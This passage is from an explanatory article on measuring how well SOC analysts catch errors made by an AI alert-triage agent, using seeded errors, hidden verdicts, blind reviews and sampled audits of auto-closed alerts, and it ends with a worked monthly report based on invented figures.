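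A high catch rate can also come from a general tendency to be suspicious rather than from skill at spotting errors. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin-baggage screeners never raised an alarm when there was no projected threat, while one did so 19% of the time. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items. A SOC should likewise report d together with f, since analysts who override everything will catch every seeded error.

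Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Airports project threat images partly because people miss rare targets, and frequent tests keep screeners alert. In the invented month, 100 seeded errors would raise the number of wrong verdicts in the queue from 50 to 150. Analysts might then catch more real attacks, but catch fewer once the seeding stopped. Buser and colleagues also mention that a screener may assume a bag is safe after the system reports that it contains no test image. Analysts might make the same mistake if the software told them that a suspicious alert was not a test.

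### Hiding the AI's verdict

To test whether the AI's verdict causes analysts to miss attacks, the SOC can hide the verdict and explanation on a random share of alerts, then compare analysts' decisions with those on alerts where they saw both. Seeded errors don't show this, because analysts might have missed the same attacks without the verdict. Software should choose the alerts, because analysts would probably want to see the verdict on difficult ones. The queue order should also be the same with and without the verdict. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the order differed between the groups, which made the cause of the extra misses uncertain.

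This test quickly shows how the verdict affects mistaken overrides and decision times, because most alerts are harmless. It takes much longer to show an effect on the catch rate. If the SOC hides 5% of the 10,000 verdicts, only two or three of the 500 hidden ones will be wrong. The SOC would therefore have to plant attacks in both groups. It would need about 80 in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, or about 350 in each for a fall from 70% to 60%.

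Hiding verdicts slows analysts down, may lead to more false alarms, and can be hard to arrange in a working SOC. Banstola and colleagues wanted to disrupt the university's analysts as little as possible and considered controlled experiments infeasible there.

Teams can run an easier check before they put the AI into use. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* describes a "shadow mode", in which the agent and the analysts judge the same alerts independently. The vendor compared its agents with about 35,000 human investigations this way. The comparison shows how often people disagree with the AI before its verdicts can influence them, a useful baseline for the later override rate.

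Swimlane treats a type of case as a candidate for automatic closure once the agent agrees with analysts at least 98% of the time. This standard is weak when attacks are rare, because an AI that called every alert benign could meet it.

### Reviewing decisions blind

A blind second review checks whether each override or acceptance was right. The reviewer receives the alert and the evidence, but not the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. The SOC should mix overrides with acceptances, because a reviewer who receives only overrides knows what the first analyst decided. It should also remove the analyst's notes and any record of later actions, such as disabling an account.

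A reviewer who sees the first decision is not independent, because agreeing takes less work than investigating again and avoids criticising a colleague. Suppose a reviewer is given the 100 overrides from the invented month and approves half of them unread. The reviewer would confirm those 50 plus the 15 correct overrides in the other half, for a total of 65 when only 30 were correct. The SOC would then estimate that the AI gave 108 wrong verdicts (65 ÷ 0.6), more than twice the true number. Approving acceptances unread would instead make the SOC undercount the AI's errors, because a missed attack would count as a correct decision by both the AI and the analyst.

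Reviewers also make mistakes. Among 1,000 accepted benign verdicts, about two would be missed attacks, but a reviewer who misjudged 1% of the harmless alerts would wrongly report about 10 others as attacks. A third person should investigate any disagreement before the SOC counts it. If the first analyst and the reviewer both make a mistake because they lack the same log, the review won't reveal it. At half an hour per alert, reviewing the 100 overrides takes about 50 hours.

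### Auditing auto-closed alerts

Analysts can't override verdicts they never see, so the SOC has to audit a random sample of auto-closed alerts to measure errors among them. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 reviews with no missed attacks to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures are missed attacks. If the audit finds one missed attack, the SOC needs about 4,700 reviews in total. At half an hour each, 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, and the AI may have changed before the SOC finishes.

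An audit finds more errors if it samples risky types of alert more heavily. The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 99.3% of real brute-force cases, in which attackers guess passwords, but only 94.0% of real misconfiguration cases. It therefore missed misconfiguration cases more than eight times as often.

Suppose a SOC auto-closes 9,000 reported emails and 1,000 foreign logins in a month, and that 2 of the emails and 10 of the logins were attacks. It has time for 600 audits.

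| Sample | Missed attacks found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 600 alerts chosen at random | 0.7 | 48% |
| 300 emails and 300 logins | 3.1 | 3% |

The SOC must then weight the results. Each audited login represents 3.3 logins, and each audited email represents 30 emails. If the auditors find three missed attacks, all among the logins, the estimate is 10 wrong closures in 10,000, or 0.1%. Dividing 3 by 600 would give 0.5%, five times too high.

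The SOC learns less about emails this way. Even if it finds no attacks in 300 emails, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 90 missed attacks among the 9,000. A team may also be wrong about which alerts are risky, so it should audit some of every type.

### Sampling methods that SOCs publish

A few security providers describe how they check their work. Peters and Hencinski (2021) explain that Expel's SOC sends its analysts about 500 alerts a day and checks 20 of them. Software selects the sample at random from the day and night shifts, and an inspector follows a fixed list of checks. Expel also inspects samples of its longer investigations and confirmed incidents.

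The method comes from factories, which inspect a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch. The current rules are in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). MalcomVetter's *Introducing AQL for Cyber* describes how the security company Wirespeed applies the method to automated verdicts. Wirespeed inspects 20 verdicts from a batch of 100 and allows two minor defects, one major defect (such as a false alarm) and no missed attacks. If the sample contains a missed attack, people must inspect the whole batch.

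A check that allows no missed attacks can still pass when there are some, because a small sample will usually contain none of them. If one of the 100 verdicts is a missed attack, a sample of 20 has an 80% chance of leaving it out. If five of Expel's 500 alerts were missed attacks, its daily sample would contain none of them about 81% of the time. These checks are better at finding common faults, such as a step that analysts often skip. However, Expel would check 3,000 alerts in 150 days, and could combine the results to estimate how often rarer errors occur.

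*Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that experts at Intezer, another vendor, review a random 5% of all alerts. Intezer says these reviews, combined with customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, give a margin of error below 2%. If that means two percentage points, it is too wide to distinguish one wrong closure in 1,000 from one in 100. Customers choose when to vote, so adding their votes could bias the random sample.

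Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, weights its audit results by category so that no single type of alert dominates the average, but it publishes neither sample sizes nor results. PwC estimates that SOC teams usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and offers an AI agent that reviews all of them. Reviewing every ticket avoids the limits of a small sample, but the agent could repeat the triage AI's mistakes, especially if both use similar models. A SOC would need to test the agent with known attacks and human audits.

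### Should analysts review benign verdicts at all?

Bono argues that reviewing benign verdicts costs time and adds little protection, because analysts usually agree with them anyway.

The main objection to stopping these reviews is that the SOC also stops receiving reports of the AI's errors. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* points out that auto-closed alerts "do not file tickets". The SOC may learn of a mistake only after a breach, when investigators find the first sign of the attack among the closed alerts. D3 sells a competing product, but its argument holds for any system that closes alerts without review.

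Losing these reports could also affect how the AI learns. Microsoft's agent can adjust to analysts' feedback on email alerts, and Elastic gives its agents analysts' reasons for closing past cases. If analysts see only malicious verdicts, every correction they make changes a malicious verdict to harmless. An AI that learned only from those corrections could become more likely to call attacks harmless.

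In the invented month, reviewing 10,000 benign verdicts would take 300 hours at the 1.8 minutes per harmless email in Microsoft's trial. Analysts who catch 60% of attacks would find 30 of the 50. They would also make 70 mistaken overrides, which would take another 35 hours to investigate. Spending 300 hours on audits instead would allow 600 thorough investigations, which would find about three attacks. The audit gives a better estimate of the AI's error rate but stops far fewer attacks.

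Bono's argument from analyst time is therefore stronger than his argument from agreement, since the analysts in his trial caught more than half of the wrong benign verdicts. At an error rate of 0.5%, full review finds one attack for every 10 or 11 hours of work, which many SOCs would probably consider worthwhile. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, finding one would take more than 100 hours, and analysts could probably prevent more harm with other work. A SOC could reasonably continue to review alerts that are risky or that the AI is unsure about, and close the rest automatically. It would still have to audit the closed alerts to tell whether the AI's error rate had risen.

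### A monthly report

The following report covers the invented month in which analysts reviewed 10,000 benign verdicts and 500 malicious ones. Blind reviewers judged every override.

| Alert type | Benign verdicts reviewed | Overridden | Confirmed | Malicious verdicts reviewed | Overridden | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) | 15 | 300 | 45 (15%) | 42 |
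| Foreign logins | 3,000 | 54 (1.8%) | 6 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 51 |
| Malware | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 9 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 4 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 30 (30%) | 500 | 110 (22%) | 97 (88%) |

Foreign logins have the highest override rate for benign verdicts, but only six of those 54 overrides were right. The confirmed overrides show that the AI's benign verdicts were wrong for at least 0.2% of logins and at least 0.9% of malware alerts. The SOC should therefore examine the AI's malware verdicts first, although analysts may just be better at catching those errors. The AI's malicious verdicts on logins are also poor, since analysts rightly reversed 51 of 150. Access to staff travel plans might prevent many of these errors.

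The SOC also auto-closed 10,000 alerts and audited 600 of them. The audited miss rate (missed attacks as a share of closures) was 0.1% after weighting. All three attacks the auditors found were foreign logins, which suggests that about 1% of the auto-closed logins were attacks. The SOC should send foreign logins to analysts until it understands why the AI missed these three.

Software randomly assigned the reviewed alerts to a day team and a night team:

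| Benign verdicts | Day team | Night team |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overridden | 50 (1.0%) | 50 (1.0%) |
| Confirmed overrides | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| Seeded errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Estimated wrong verdicts | 25 | 25 |
| Estimated missed attacks | 5 | 15 |
| Median time to accept a verdict | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |

The teams have the same override rate and use the same AI, but the night team misses about three times as many attacks. The difference in seeded errors is almost certainly not due to chance (a rough 95% range is 22 to 58 percentage points), though the difference in confirmed overrides could be.

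The night team accepts verdicts much faster, so its manager should first check whether it has enough people for the number of alerts. A test that hides the AI's verdict would help narrow down the cause. If night analysts then catch about 80% of planted attacks, they probably rely on the verdict too much when they can see it, and the SOC could try showing it only after they have looked at the evidence. If they still catch only 40%, they may need more time, training or access to logs.

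The day team's main problem is its 30 mistaken overrides, which wasted about 15 hours. Better information about foreign logins would probably prevent some of them. Telling both teams to override less might save the day team a few hours, but it could make the night team miss even more attacks.
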